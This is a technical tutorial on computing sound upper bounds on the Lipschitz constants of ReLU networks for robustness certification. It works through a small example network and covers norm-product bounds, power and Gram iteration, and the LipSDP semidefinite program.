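# Sound Lipschitz bounds for ReLU networks: how they are computed, and why validity comes before tightness

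## What a Lipschitz bound is and why a loose one still certifies

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 from any starting point, in any direction, moves the output by at most 0.3. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician who used bounds of this kind to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

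Machine learning researchers took up Lipschitz bounds because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained network misclassifies although they differ from ordinary ones by too little for a person to notice. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, one of the first groups to describe these examples looked for their cause in how much the network could amplify a disturbance. The group treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded the amplification of each, and found that the bounds were very large.

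Testing a few thousand altered inputs cannot rule out such failures, because an untested input may still cause one. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant covers every input in a region, so the network's output at a single point is enough to prove a statement about all the points around it. Such a proved statement is called a certificate, and a program that tries to prove one is called a verifier.

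Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so in practice people use a number that some method returns as an upper bound. That number may be above or below the true constant, but only a number below it can lead to a false certificate. A *sound* (equivalently, *valid*) bound comes with a proof that it is at least as large as the true constant.

### The pieces of a ReLU network

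A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases, to produce its pre-activations. A hidden layer then applies a nonlinear function to each pre-activation separately. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A pre-activation and its ReLU together make up a neuron.

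Two inputs and four neurons are enough to follow the whole subject by hand. Let the first layer have weights W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and biases b1 = (0, 0), and the second W2 = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and b2 = (0.5, −3.5). The output adds the two second-layer neurons, with weights (1, 1) and no bias. Written out for an input (x1, x2), the network computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- z3 = max(0, z1) − max(0, z2) + 0.5
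- z4 = max(0, z1) + max(0, z2) − 3.5
- f(x) = max(0, z3) + max(0, z4)

A neuron in a ReLU network is on when its pre-activation is positive. If we fix which neurons are on, each ReLU either passes its input through or replaces it with zero, so the network computes one affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. When the input moves far enough to switch a neuron, the network computes a different affine function. The two functions agree at the border because a ReLU switches exactly where its pre-activation is zero. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces.

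*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) also proved the converse, that every continuous piecewise affine function with a single output can be written as a ReLU network of modest depth. ReLU networks can therefore be arbitrarily steep, so any limit on a network's steepness has to come from its particular weights.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) define an activation pattern as the list of neurons that are on, and an activation region as the set of inputs that share a pattern. They also found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use. The choice of definition can change the number of regions but not the Lipschitz constant, which depends only on the slopes that occur.

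Now let each coordinate vary by up to 0.5 around the input (1, 0.5), so x1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x2 from 0 to 1. Throughout this box, z1 lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the first neuron is always on. The second is on where x1 exceeds x2 and off elsewhere.

Where the second neuron is on, the terms in x1 cancel in z3, which leaves 2·x2 + 0.5, a positive number. At the same time z4 equals 2·x1 − 3.5, which is at most −0.5. Where the second neuron is off, z3 = x1 + x2 + 0.5 is again positive, and z4 = x1 + x2 − 3.5 is at most −1.5, because neither coordinate exceeds 1 in that corner of the box. Of the sixteen conceivable patterns, the box contains two:

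| Part of the box | Neurons that are on | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 greater than x2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2·x2 + 0.5 | (0, 2) |
| x1 at most x2 | 1 and 3 | x1 + x2 + 0.5 | (1, 1) |

The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and these gradients are the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. Multiplying the weight matrices after deleting the neurons that are off gives the same slopes. With neurons 1, 2 and 3 on, the first row of W2 combines the rows of W1 into (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

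At the centre, x1 exceeds x2, so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The largest output in the box is 2.5, which the network reaches wherever x2 = 1 and x1 is at least 1.

### The constant, its norms and its region

The size of a change in the input depends on the norm, the rule that assigns a length to a vector. Under the largest-coordinate norm, which takes the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the vector (0.3, −0.5) has length 0.5. The inputs within distance r of a centre form a box, which suits cases where every pixel or sensor reading may be slightly off. The Euclidean norm gives ordinary straight-line length, and the inputs within distance r form a ball.

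Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the constant for any choice of norms. For a function f on a region X, it is the smallest number that the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

never exceeds, for any two different points x and y in X. One norm measures the output change and another, possibly different, measures the input change. With a single output the numerator is just an absolute value. The constant is *global* if X is the entire input space and *local* if X is a smaller region, such as the box.

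A Lipschitz bound is usable only if its norms are stated. In a 784-pixel image, the Euclidean length of a change can be 28 times its largest coordinate, since 28 is the square root of 784. If a limit on each pixel's change is used in a Euclidean bound as though it were the Euclidean length, the result may understate the output change by that factor.

For one affine piece with gradient (g1, g2), moving the input by (v1, v2) changes the output by g1·v1 + g2·v2. If each coordinate can move by at most 1, the largest possible change is |g1| + |g2|, which comes from moving each coordinate by 1 in the direction that raises the output. So when we measure the input change by its largest absolute coordinate, we measure the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries. The second norm is called the *dual* of the first. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

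Any other pairing goes wrong on the piece with gradient (1, 1). Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, a factor of 2. The gradient's largest entry is 1 and its Euclidean length is about 1.41, so both are too small to bound that change.

Both pieces in the box have a sum of 2, so the local Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. A straight line between any two points of the box stays inside it, because a box is convex. The line may cross from one piece to the other, but on each stretch the output changes by at most 2 times the length of that stretch. The stretches add up to the whole distance, so the constant is at most 2. It is also at least 2, because going from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1) moves the input by 0.5 and raises the output by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5.

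On the diagonal where x1 = x2, the network has a kink and no gradient. The Clarke Jacobian takes the gradient's place there. It is the set of all averages of nearby slopes, here all vectors (t, 2 − t) with t between 0 and 1, and their absolute entries again sum to 2. More generally, Jordan and Dimakis proved that for any Lipschitz function and any pair of norms, the Lipschitz constant over an open region equals the largest operator norm among the Clarke Jacobians in that region. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An upper bound on these norms over a region is therefore also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

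The same network is steeper outside the box. At (3, 1), all four neurons are on, the gradient is (2, 2) and the factor is 4. No other activation pattern gives a larger factor, so the global constant is 4, twice the local one.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prefer local constants in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* because a global constant has to hold even for pairs of points that lie far apart, so it may not reflect how the network behaves near a given input. However, one computation of a global constant covers every input, while a local constant needs a new computation for each region.

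### From a bound to a certificate

Let L be a sound bound over a region that contains every input within distance r of a centre c. For each such input x, the output differs from f(c) by at most L times the distance from c to x, and that distance is at most r. Hence

f(x) ≤ f(c) + L·r.

If the right-hand side is below a threshold T, the output stays below T for every input within r. No other check is needed, apart from accounting for rounding, which this derivation ignores. For the running network and its box, the test is 1.5 + 0.5·L < T.

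Classifiers need a small adjustment. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* over a competing class is the predicted class's score minus the competitor's, and the prediction stands for as long as every margin is positive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the test for each competing class j as

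margin over j at c > L_j · r,

where L_j bounds the Lipschitz constant of that margin. The margin can fall by at most L_j·r on the way to any input within r, so it is still positive on arrival. The idea goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, who gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees of this type. For a specific input, they derived a lower bound on how large a manipulation has to be before it can change the decision.

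Each competing class needs its own test, because the runner-up is not always the first class that could overtake the prediction as r grows. Suppose one rival trails by 1 and its margin has Lipschitz constant 1, while another trails by 2 and its margin has constant 10. At r = 0.3, the first margin can fall by at most 0.3, so it stays positive. The second could fall by as much as 3, which exceeds its starting value of 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise gives each wrong-class margin its own constant.

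It is also possible to use one constant L for the whole vector of scores, at a price. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, prove that the prediction cannot change within a distance of

margin / (2^(1 − 1/p) · L),

where the margin is the one over the runner-up and p names the norm for both inputs and scores. The extra factor is the square root of 2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 2 for the largest-coordinate norm (p infinite). The second case is easy to picture. Every score may move by L·r, so the leader can drop by that amount while a rival climbs by it. A separate constant for each margin can be smaller than this product, since two scores that rise and fall together leave their difference almost unchanged.

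The threshold test can be written as a two-class problem in which one class has the fixed score 5 and the other's score is the running example network's output, f(x). The margin, 5 − f(x), has the same Lipschitz constant as f and equals 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 at the centre. The two-class condition 3.5 > 0.5·L is the threshold condition 1.5 + 0.5·L < 5 rearranged.

Dividing the margin by L gives a certified radius, the distance within which the decision cannot change. If L is a local bound, the radius is valid only up to the edge of the region where the bound holds. In the example, L = 2 gives 3.5 / 2 = 1.75, but 2 is a sound bound only inside the box, whose radius is 0.5. At the point (2.25, 1.75), which is 1.25 from the centre, the output is exactly 5, so a certificate for radius 1.75 would be false. The global constant 4 gives a radius of 0.875, which is valid without this limit.

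A certificate establishes that a classifier's prediction is stable around an input. As Brau and colleagues point out, if the model is confidently wrong at that input, the certificate proves only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

### Why the direction of the error matters

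The output's maximum over the box is 2.5, so it is true that the output stays below 5 and false that it stays below 2.4.

| L | 1.5 + 0.5·L | "Below 5" (true) | "Below 2.4" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, unsound | 2.25 | certificate | **false certificate** |
| 2, the exact local constant | 2.5 | certificate | no verdict |
| 4, the exact global constant | 3.5 | certificate | no verdict |
| 6, sound | 4.5 | certificate | no verdict |
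| 8, sound | 5.5 | no verdict | no verdict |

Any sound Lipschitz bound below 7 proves the true claim that the output stays below 5. The exact constant, 2, proves it with room to spare. Interval bounds on the slopes give 6, which is three times too large but still proves it. The product of the layers' norms gives 8, and the test fails because 5.5 is not less than 5. This failure is not evidence that the output ever reaches 5, since a Lipschitz test cannot show that a claim is false.

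To certify the false claim, 1.5 + 0.5·L would have to be less than 2.4, so L would have to be under 1.8. Every sound bound is at least 2, so the test fails. The same holds for every network and threshold. If a claim is false, some input x in the region has an output of at least T. A sound L guarantees that this output is at most f(c) + L·r, so f(c) + L·r is also at least T and the test fails. Increasing L only makes the test harder to pass, so an overstated L can prevent a true claim from being certified but cannot cause a false one to be certified.

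This argument fails if L is below the true constant. With L = 1.5, the test certifies that the output stays below 2.4, but the output at (1, 1) is 2.5, so the certificate is false. The same L also certifies the true claim, so a user who checked only that case would not notice the error. Worse, a smaller L yields more certificates and larger radii, so the mistake looks like an improvement in the method.

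Methods that estimate the constant from samples carry this risk. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced one such method, a robustness score called CLEVER. It measures the gradient at random points around an input and extrapolates statistically to the largest value. Sampling would be safe on the running network because both pieces have a gradient of size 2, so any sample gives the right value.

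*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a network on which the CLEVER score overestimates robustness. The construction puts a very fine staircase function, with its jumps smoothed into steep ramps, in front of an ordinary fragile network. Nearly every sample then lands on a flat step and has zero gradient, so the model gets a high robustness score although it is as fragile as before. Goodfellow summarizes the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The construction is artificial, and it does not show how often the score is wrong on networks that people train. But nothing indicates when the score is wrong, so a user who sees a good value cannot tell whether it is correct.

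The yearly competition for neural network verifiers penalizes wrong answers but not missing ones. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns 0, and an incorrect result loses 150, so one incorrect result cancels fifteen correct ones. The penalty applies to a false report of a violation as well as to a false proof.

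### Sound, complete, tight, vacuous

Infinity is also a sound bound, since it is at least as large as every network's Lipschitz constant, and it requires no computation. But it can't certify anything, because 1.5 + 0.5·L is then infinite and exceeds any finite threshold. A trustworthy certificate needs a sound bound, though soundness alone doesn't make the certificate useful.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. They also give a more realistic example of a verifier that is complete but unsound, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none. It is complete because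 a true property has no counterexamples, and unsound because the search may miss one that exists.

A Lipschitz test is the reverse, sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally guaranteed explanations of network decisions, describes the same incompleteness in a related family of methods. The property holds, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the verifier ends in a "don't know" state. The last row of the table of verdicts, with L = 8, is an example.

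A tighter bound helps, but even the exact constant does not make the test complete. Widening the box around (1, 0.5) to a radius of 1.25 brings in inputs at which all four neurons are on, so the exact local constant becomes 4 and the test gives 1.5 + 4 × 1.25 = 6.5. The true maximum over this box is 5, so the output does stay below 6, but no sound Lipschitz bound over the box can prove that from the value at the centre. The test applies the steepest slope to the whole distance, while the output rises that steeply only near the far corner. In the smaller box, the test gave the true maximum of 2.5 because the slope is 2 over the whole distance.

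A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true constant and *loose* if it is far above it. A *vacuous* bound is sound but so loose that it certifies nothing of interest. Looseness depends only on the bound and the network, while vacuity also depends on the claim. For example, the bound 8 is too loose to certify "below 5" but is enough to certify "below 6". Murray calls a whole certifier vacuous if it certifies no input. Shi and colleagues judge that products of layer norms typically give vacuous bounds. The 8 above is consistent with this, though with four neurons the bound is still only mildly loose.

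The certified radius is the margin divided by L, so a useful certificate also requires a large enough margin. Brau and colleagues note that a network with a small, exactly known constant can still be "certifiable but useless" if it was not trained to produce large margins, because its certificates are correct but their radii are close to zero. A large margin is equally uninformative without a bound on L, since multiplying a classifier's output weights by ten multiplies every margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any input's distance to the nearest change of class.

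## Bounding the whole network from its weights

The fastest way to compute a sound bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply one factor per layer, using only the weight matrices. The bound is sound because each layer can lengthen the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor. The layer adds the same bias to both signals, so the bias cancels in their difference. Multiplying by the weight matrix W then lengthens the difference by at most a factor of the operator norm ‖W‖.

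The ReLU that follows never lengthens the difference. Let a and b be the two values of one pre-activation. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If neither is positive, the difference becomes 0. If only a is positive, the difference becomes a, which is at most a − b because b is zero or negative. No coordinate of the difference grows in absolute value, so neither its largest absolute coordinate nor its Euclidean length grows.

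Stretching by at most 2 and then by at most 3 is stretching by at most 6. Luo and colleagues prove the general rule, that the constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants. For a ReLU network with weight matrices W1 to WK, this gives

L ≤ ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖WK‖.

Where two branches of a network add their outputs, as with a skip connection, the branches' Lipschitz constants add instead of multiplying. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) combines such steps into AutoLip, which bounds any function that automatic differentiation can handle. For a plain ReLU network, AutoLip returns the product of its weight matrices' norms.

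### The product in two norms

Under the largest-coordinate norm, a matrix's operator norm is its largest row sum of absolute values. In the running example, every row of the three weight matrices has two entries of size 1, so each matrix has norm 2. The product of the norms is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8, while the network's true global Lipschitz constant is 4.

The excess comes from the step between the first two layers. The first matrix sends the input change (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2). No input change with coordinates between −1 and 1 gives (2, 2), because the absolute values of the output's two coordinates add up to at most 2. But the product uses only the number 2 from the first layer, so it must also allow for (2, 2).

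The Euclidean norm gives a tighter bound here. The first two matrices are √2 times a reflection and √2 times a rotation, so each stretches every vector by √2. The output row (1, 1) has length √2, so the product of the three norms is √2 · √2 · √2 = 2√2, or about 2.83. This bound is relative to the Euclidean length of the input change, which is at most √d times its largest coordinate when there are d inputs. With two inputs, the output therefore changes by at most 2√2 · √2 = 4 times the largest coordinate of the input change, and 4 is the exact constant. Unlike the bound of 8, it is small enough to certify "below 5".

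If the true constant is at most 8 and also at most 4, it is at most 4. The smaller of two sound bounds is therefore sound, provided that both use the same norms and hold over the region in question. A global bound holds over every region. Computing both products is worthwhile because neither norm always gives the smaller bound. On a 784-pixel image, the product of row sums may well be smaller, because converting the other product to the same norms multiplies it by 28. Both bounds must be sound, because if either is below the true constant, the minimum will be too.

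### Approaching the spectral norm from above

A row sum takes one pass through the matrix, but the spectral norm of a large matrix is computed iteratively, usually by power iteration, which Scaman and Virmaux use for AutoLip. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, alternating with its transpose if the matrix is not symmetric. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the latest multiplication changes the vector's length.

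The matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. Applying it repeatedly to (1, 1) gives (2, 1), (4, 1) and (8, 1), and the vector's length grows by factors of √(5/2) ≈ 1.58, √(17/5) ≈ 1.84 and √(65/17) ≈ 1.96. All three estimates are too small. An estimate of this kind can never exceed the norm, because it is the factor by which one particular vector grows, and the norm is the largest such factor over all vectors.

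The errors multiply along with the norms. A network with three layers that use this matrix, with ReLUs in between, has a Lipschitz constant of 8, because each layer doubles a positive first coordinate. One step of power iteration per layer gives 1.58 · 1.58 · 1.58 = 3.95, less than half of the true value. That may be harmless in training, where the estimate is only used to discourage large weights, but a certificate based on it can be false.

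Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from the other side. They start from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. They then replace the matrix G by its Gram matrix GᵀG, whose spectral norm is the square of the original one. The square root of the Gram matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore another upper bound on the norm of G. Each repetition squares the stretch factors once more, so the largest dominates the sum and the excess shrinks. For diag(2, 1), the Gram matrices are diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1):

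| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | √5 = 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.84 | √17 to the power 1/2 = 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.96 | √257 to the power 1/4 = 2.001 |

Delattre and colleagues proved that every step of Gram iteration gives an upper bound, so a user can stop at any time. In their comparison, its error fell to machine precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each step multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration needs only matrix-vector products. The matrix entries grow so quickly that the program must rescale them at every step and undo the scaling at the end. On a real computer, the guarantee holds only if the program rounds upward throughout.

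Convolutional layers, which apply one small array of weights (the kernel) at every position of an image, have matrices too large to write out. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the matrix for an n-by-n image into n² small blocks, and the layer's norm is the largest norm among them. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all the blocks at once. Their proof covers this wrap-around padding, but most convolutional networks pad the image with a constant such as zero. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) bounds the layer's norm by the square root of the kernel's area times a norm of the kernel itself, for any padding and any image size. Computing the kernel's norm requires a maximum over complex vectors, and the paper gives a kernel for which using only real vectors produces a number below the layer's true norm.

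### Why the product is often far too large

Scaman and Virmaux explain the looseness through the directions that each layer stretches most. The product is exact only if one layer's most-stretched direction, after passing through the ReLUs, matches the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs can do little to align the two because they can only scale each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1. For two random directions in a very wide layer, even the best choice of active neurons preserves a factor of only 1/π. This loss compounds across layers, so with five weight matrices and four ReLU layers in between, the product could be too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. This idealized estimate assumes that each matrix has one dominant direction and that the directions are independent.

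SeqLip bounds each pair of neighbouring layers together and looks for the worst on–off setting of the neurons between them. It can try every setting when a layer has up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses a greedy search, which may miss the worst setting and return a number that is too small.

The excess ranges from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰ in the published cases collected by Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. The largest is for a 100-layer network with random weights.

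Part of the excess is an accident of how someone wrote the network down. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function. The product of norms does change. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(10·x1) + 10·ReLU(x2).

The hidden matrix diag(10, 1) has spectral norm 10 and the output row (1, 10) has length 10.05, so the product of the norms is 100.5. Multiplying the second neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, and it can now be written as ReLU(10·x1) + ReLU(10·x2). The matrices become diag(10, 10) and (1, 1), and the product falls to 10√2 ≈ 14.1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues prove that a bad scaling can make the product arbitrarily large for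 any ReLU network.

Users can also exploit this freedom to tighten the bound. Every positive scaling leaves the function unchanged, so every resulting product is a sound bound, and a search for a smaller one can stop at any point without losing soundness. On an MNIST network (a classifier of handwritten digits) with three layers of width 100, Kuang and colleagues lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds with a standard optimizer.

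### LipSDP: using the slope of each ReLU

The proof of the product bound used only the fact that a ReLU's outputs are never further apart than its inputs. A ReLU's output also never falls when its input rises, unlike that of −x, which has only the first property. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) used this additional fact to derive a tighter bound, called LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

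Consider one hidden layer, f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c. For two inputs, let d be the difference between them and e the difference between the two lists of ReLU outputs. The pre-activations differ by Wd. A ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so for each neuron i the number eᵢ lies between 0 and (Wd)ᵢ. Then eᵢ and (Wd)ᵢ − eᵢ never have opposite signs, and

eᵢ · ((Wd)ᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0.

The aim is to prove that ‖Ve‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm. Give each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0, and suppose that for all vectors d and e

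‖Ve‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2 · Σ tᵢ · eᵢ · ((Wd)ᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ 0.

When d and e come from two actual inputs, the sum is at least zero. Dropping it cannot increase the left-hand side, so ‖Ve‖² − ρ‖d‖² ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a quadratic expression in d and e. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, its coefficients form the matrix in this condition:

```
             [  −ρI        WᵀT     ]
M(ρ, T)  =   [                     ]   ⪯  0
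             [   TW     VᵀV − 2T   ]
```

The notation ⪯ 0 means that the expression is not positive for any d and e. Since ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

The condition covers all d and e, including pairs that no two inputs produce. It is therefore a relaxation, which replaces the exact set of cases with a larger set that is easier to describe. The bound remains sound, though it may be higher than with the exact set.

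Two functions with one input and two hidden neurons show both outcomes. The absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with W = (1, −1)ᵀ and V = (1, 1). Both matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. With both multipliers equal to 1 and ρ = 1, the expression is

(e1 + e2)² − d² + 2·e1·(d − e1) + 2·e2·(−d − e2) = −(d − e1 + e2)².

A negative square is never positive, so the condition holds and LipSDP gives √1 = 1, the exact constant.

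The function x itself equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Only a sign in V has changed, and the true constant and the product are again 1 and 2. With both multipliers equal to 2 and ρ = 4, the expression becomes

(e1 − e2)² − 4d² + 4·e1·(d − e1) + 4·e2·(−d − e2) = −(2d − e1 + e2)² − 2(e1 + e2)².

The bound is therefore √4 = 2, and no other multipliers improve on it. If both neurons have slope 1, then e1 = d and e2 = −d, and both slope terms vanish for any choice of multipliers. This leaves 4d² − ρd², so ρ has to be at least 4. In the actual network, the two neurons are never on together, because x and −x are never both positive, but the condition treats their slopes as independent.

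| Function | True constant | Product of norms | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pauli, Havens and colleagues describe the same loss in a practical setting in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024). The MaxMin activation sorts two numbers, which never increases the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Rewriting it with ReLUs of x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 and applying LipSDP gives ρ = 2, a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41. If both ReLUs could be on at once, both outputs would copy x1, which would stretch some changes by √2. Pauli and colleagues recover the exact value with constraints made for sorting, which use its preservation of the sum of the inputs.

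For a deeper network, the slope inequalities of all hidden neurons enter one larger matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with a separate multiplier for each neuron LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which makes it faster to compute but gives a looser bound. Their third version, which coupled pairs of neurons, relies on an incorrect lemma, so T has to be diagonal. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling neurons does not change the LipSDP-Neuron bound, because the multipliers adjust to the scaling. LipSDP-Layer can't adjust for each neuron separately, so a bad scaling can loosen its bound, as it does the product bound.

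### Any feasible point gives a bound

If ρ and a set of nonnegative multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality, then √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Such a pair is called a *feasible point* of the program. The solver looks for a feasible point with a small ρ to make the bound tighter, but the bound is valid even if ρ is not the smallest possible.

The product bound is itself a feasible point. Set every multiplier to ‖V‖² and ρ to ‖V‖²·‖W‖². Since ‖Ve‖² is at most ‖V‖²·‖e‖², the expression is at most

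−‖V‖² · ‖e − Wd‖² + ‖V‖² · (‖Wd‖² − ‖W‖² · ‖d‖²),

and neither term is ever positive. The best LipSDP bound for one hidden layer is therefore never worse than the product. For the function x, this recipe gives multipliers of 2 and ρ = 4, the values in the table's last row.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) rely on this freedom in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*. Their method penalizes ρ while training the weights and holds the multipliers fixed at feasible values, because optimizing the weights and multipliers together would make the problem non-convex. The fixed multipliers may be far from optimal for the new weights, but the bound remains sound. They also stress that the matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition, so even its best ρ does not in general give the Lipschitz constant.

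An infeasible point proves nothing, and numerical solvers often return points that violate the constraints slightly. With both multipliers equal to t, the expression for the absolute value is

(1 − t)·(e1 + e2)² − t·(d − e1 + e2)² + (t − ρ)·d².

The expression is never positive if and only if t ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ t. A solver that stops early at t = 1.2 and ρ = 1.44 gives the bound √ρ = 1.2, which is valid but loose. A solver that returns t = ρ = 0.998 gives √ρ ≈ 0.999, which is below the true constant. This violation is easy to overlook because the expression is only 0.008, instead of zero or less, at d = 0 and e1 = e2 = 1.

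The remedy is to keep the solver's multipliers, roughly, and recompute ρ. First, raise the multipliers until 2T − VᵀV is positive definite, which means that its smallest eigenvalue is above zero. The smallest ρ that satisfies the matrix inequality is then the largest eigenvalue of

WᵀT · (2T − VᵀV)⁻¹ · TW.

In the example, raising t from 0.998 to 1.01 gives ρ = 1.01 and the bound 1.005. This loosens the bound by half a percent and restores the proof, as long as the program rounds the eigenvalue upward. The proof then no longer depends on the solver's accuracy, because the solver only supplies the multipliers.

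### What the weights leave open

The biases b and c do not appear in the matrix inequality, and they do not appear in the product of norms either. For the function x, this alone explains the bound of 2. Give both hidden neurons a bias of 1, and the network becomes

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1).

Between −1 and 1 both neurons are on, and the output is (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x. This network has the same weights as the unbiased one, but its true constant is 2. A sound method that uses only the weights must return at least 2 for both networks, so its bound for the unbiased one is loose.

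Kuang and colleagues construct networks with d hidden neurons whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of d as the biases alone change. In another example, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds into z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, and so is the true constant. But suitable biases would activate both neurons at once and give a Lipschitz constant of a million, so every sound bound computed from the weights alone is at least a million.

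For classifiers of MNIST digits with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron was tighter than SeqLip and one other method and came close to a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product of the weight matrices. They concluded that LipSDP-Neuron almost matches the true constant. However, this norm is not always a lower bound for a ReLU network. For a network that computes the function x, the norm is 2, twice the true constant. The norm is the Lipschitz constant of the network with every neuron on. Large enough biases can always turn every neuron on, so no sound method that uses only the weights can go below this norm. The comparison therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the best that such a method can do. On the running network, all four neurons are on at (3, 1), so LipSDP, the Euclidean product and the true constant are all 2.83.

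Additional constraints can tighten LipSDP's bound where it falls short of that limit. Each slope inequality involves only one neuron, but the outputs of several ReLUs also satisfy joint inequalities. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) characterized all the quadratic inequalities satisfied by differences in ReLU inputs and outputs. They tested this set on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. The product of the network's weight norms is about 2.53. LipSDP gives a bound of 1.2528 with the slope inequalities and 1.1817 with the complete set.

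Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested how tight the new bound is by sampling ten million pairs of inputs. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 1.1817. Any observed ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the new bound is exact to the digits shown.

The complete set is impractical for larger networks because it imposes 4ⁿ conditions for n hidden neurons, one for each pair of on–off patterns. With three neurons there are 64 conditions, and the run took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3; twenty neurons would require about a trillion. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derived a smaller family of joint inequalities that avoids this growth, but in their example it left the bound at 1.2528.

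### Working layer by layer

Even with diagonal multipliers, the semidefinite program becomes slow to solve for large networks. Fazlyab and colleagues reported in 2019 that LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes, about 140 times as long, for 3,000. They cut deep networks into short pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. A network with 500 layers of 100 neurons then took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and under 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. The product is still a sound bound, but each cut adds some of the looseness that comes from multiplying separate bounds.

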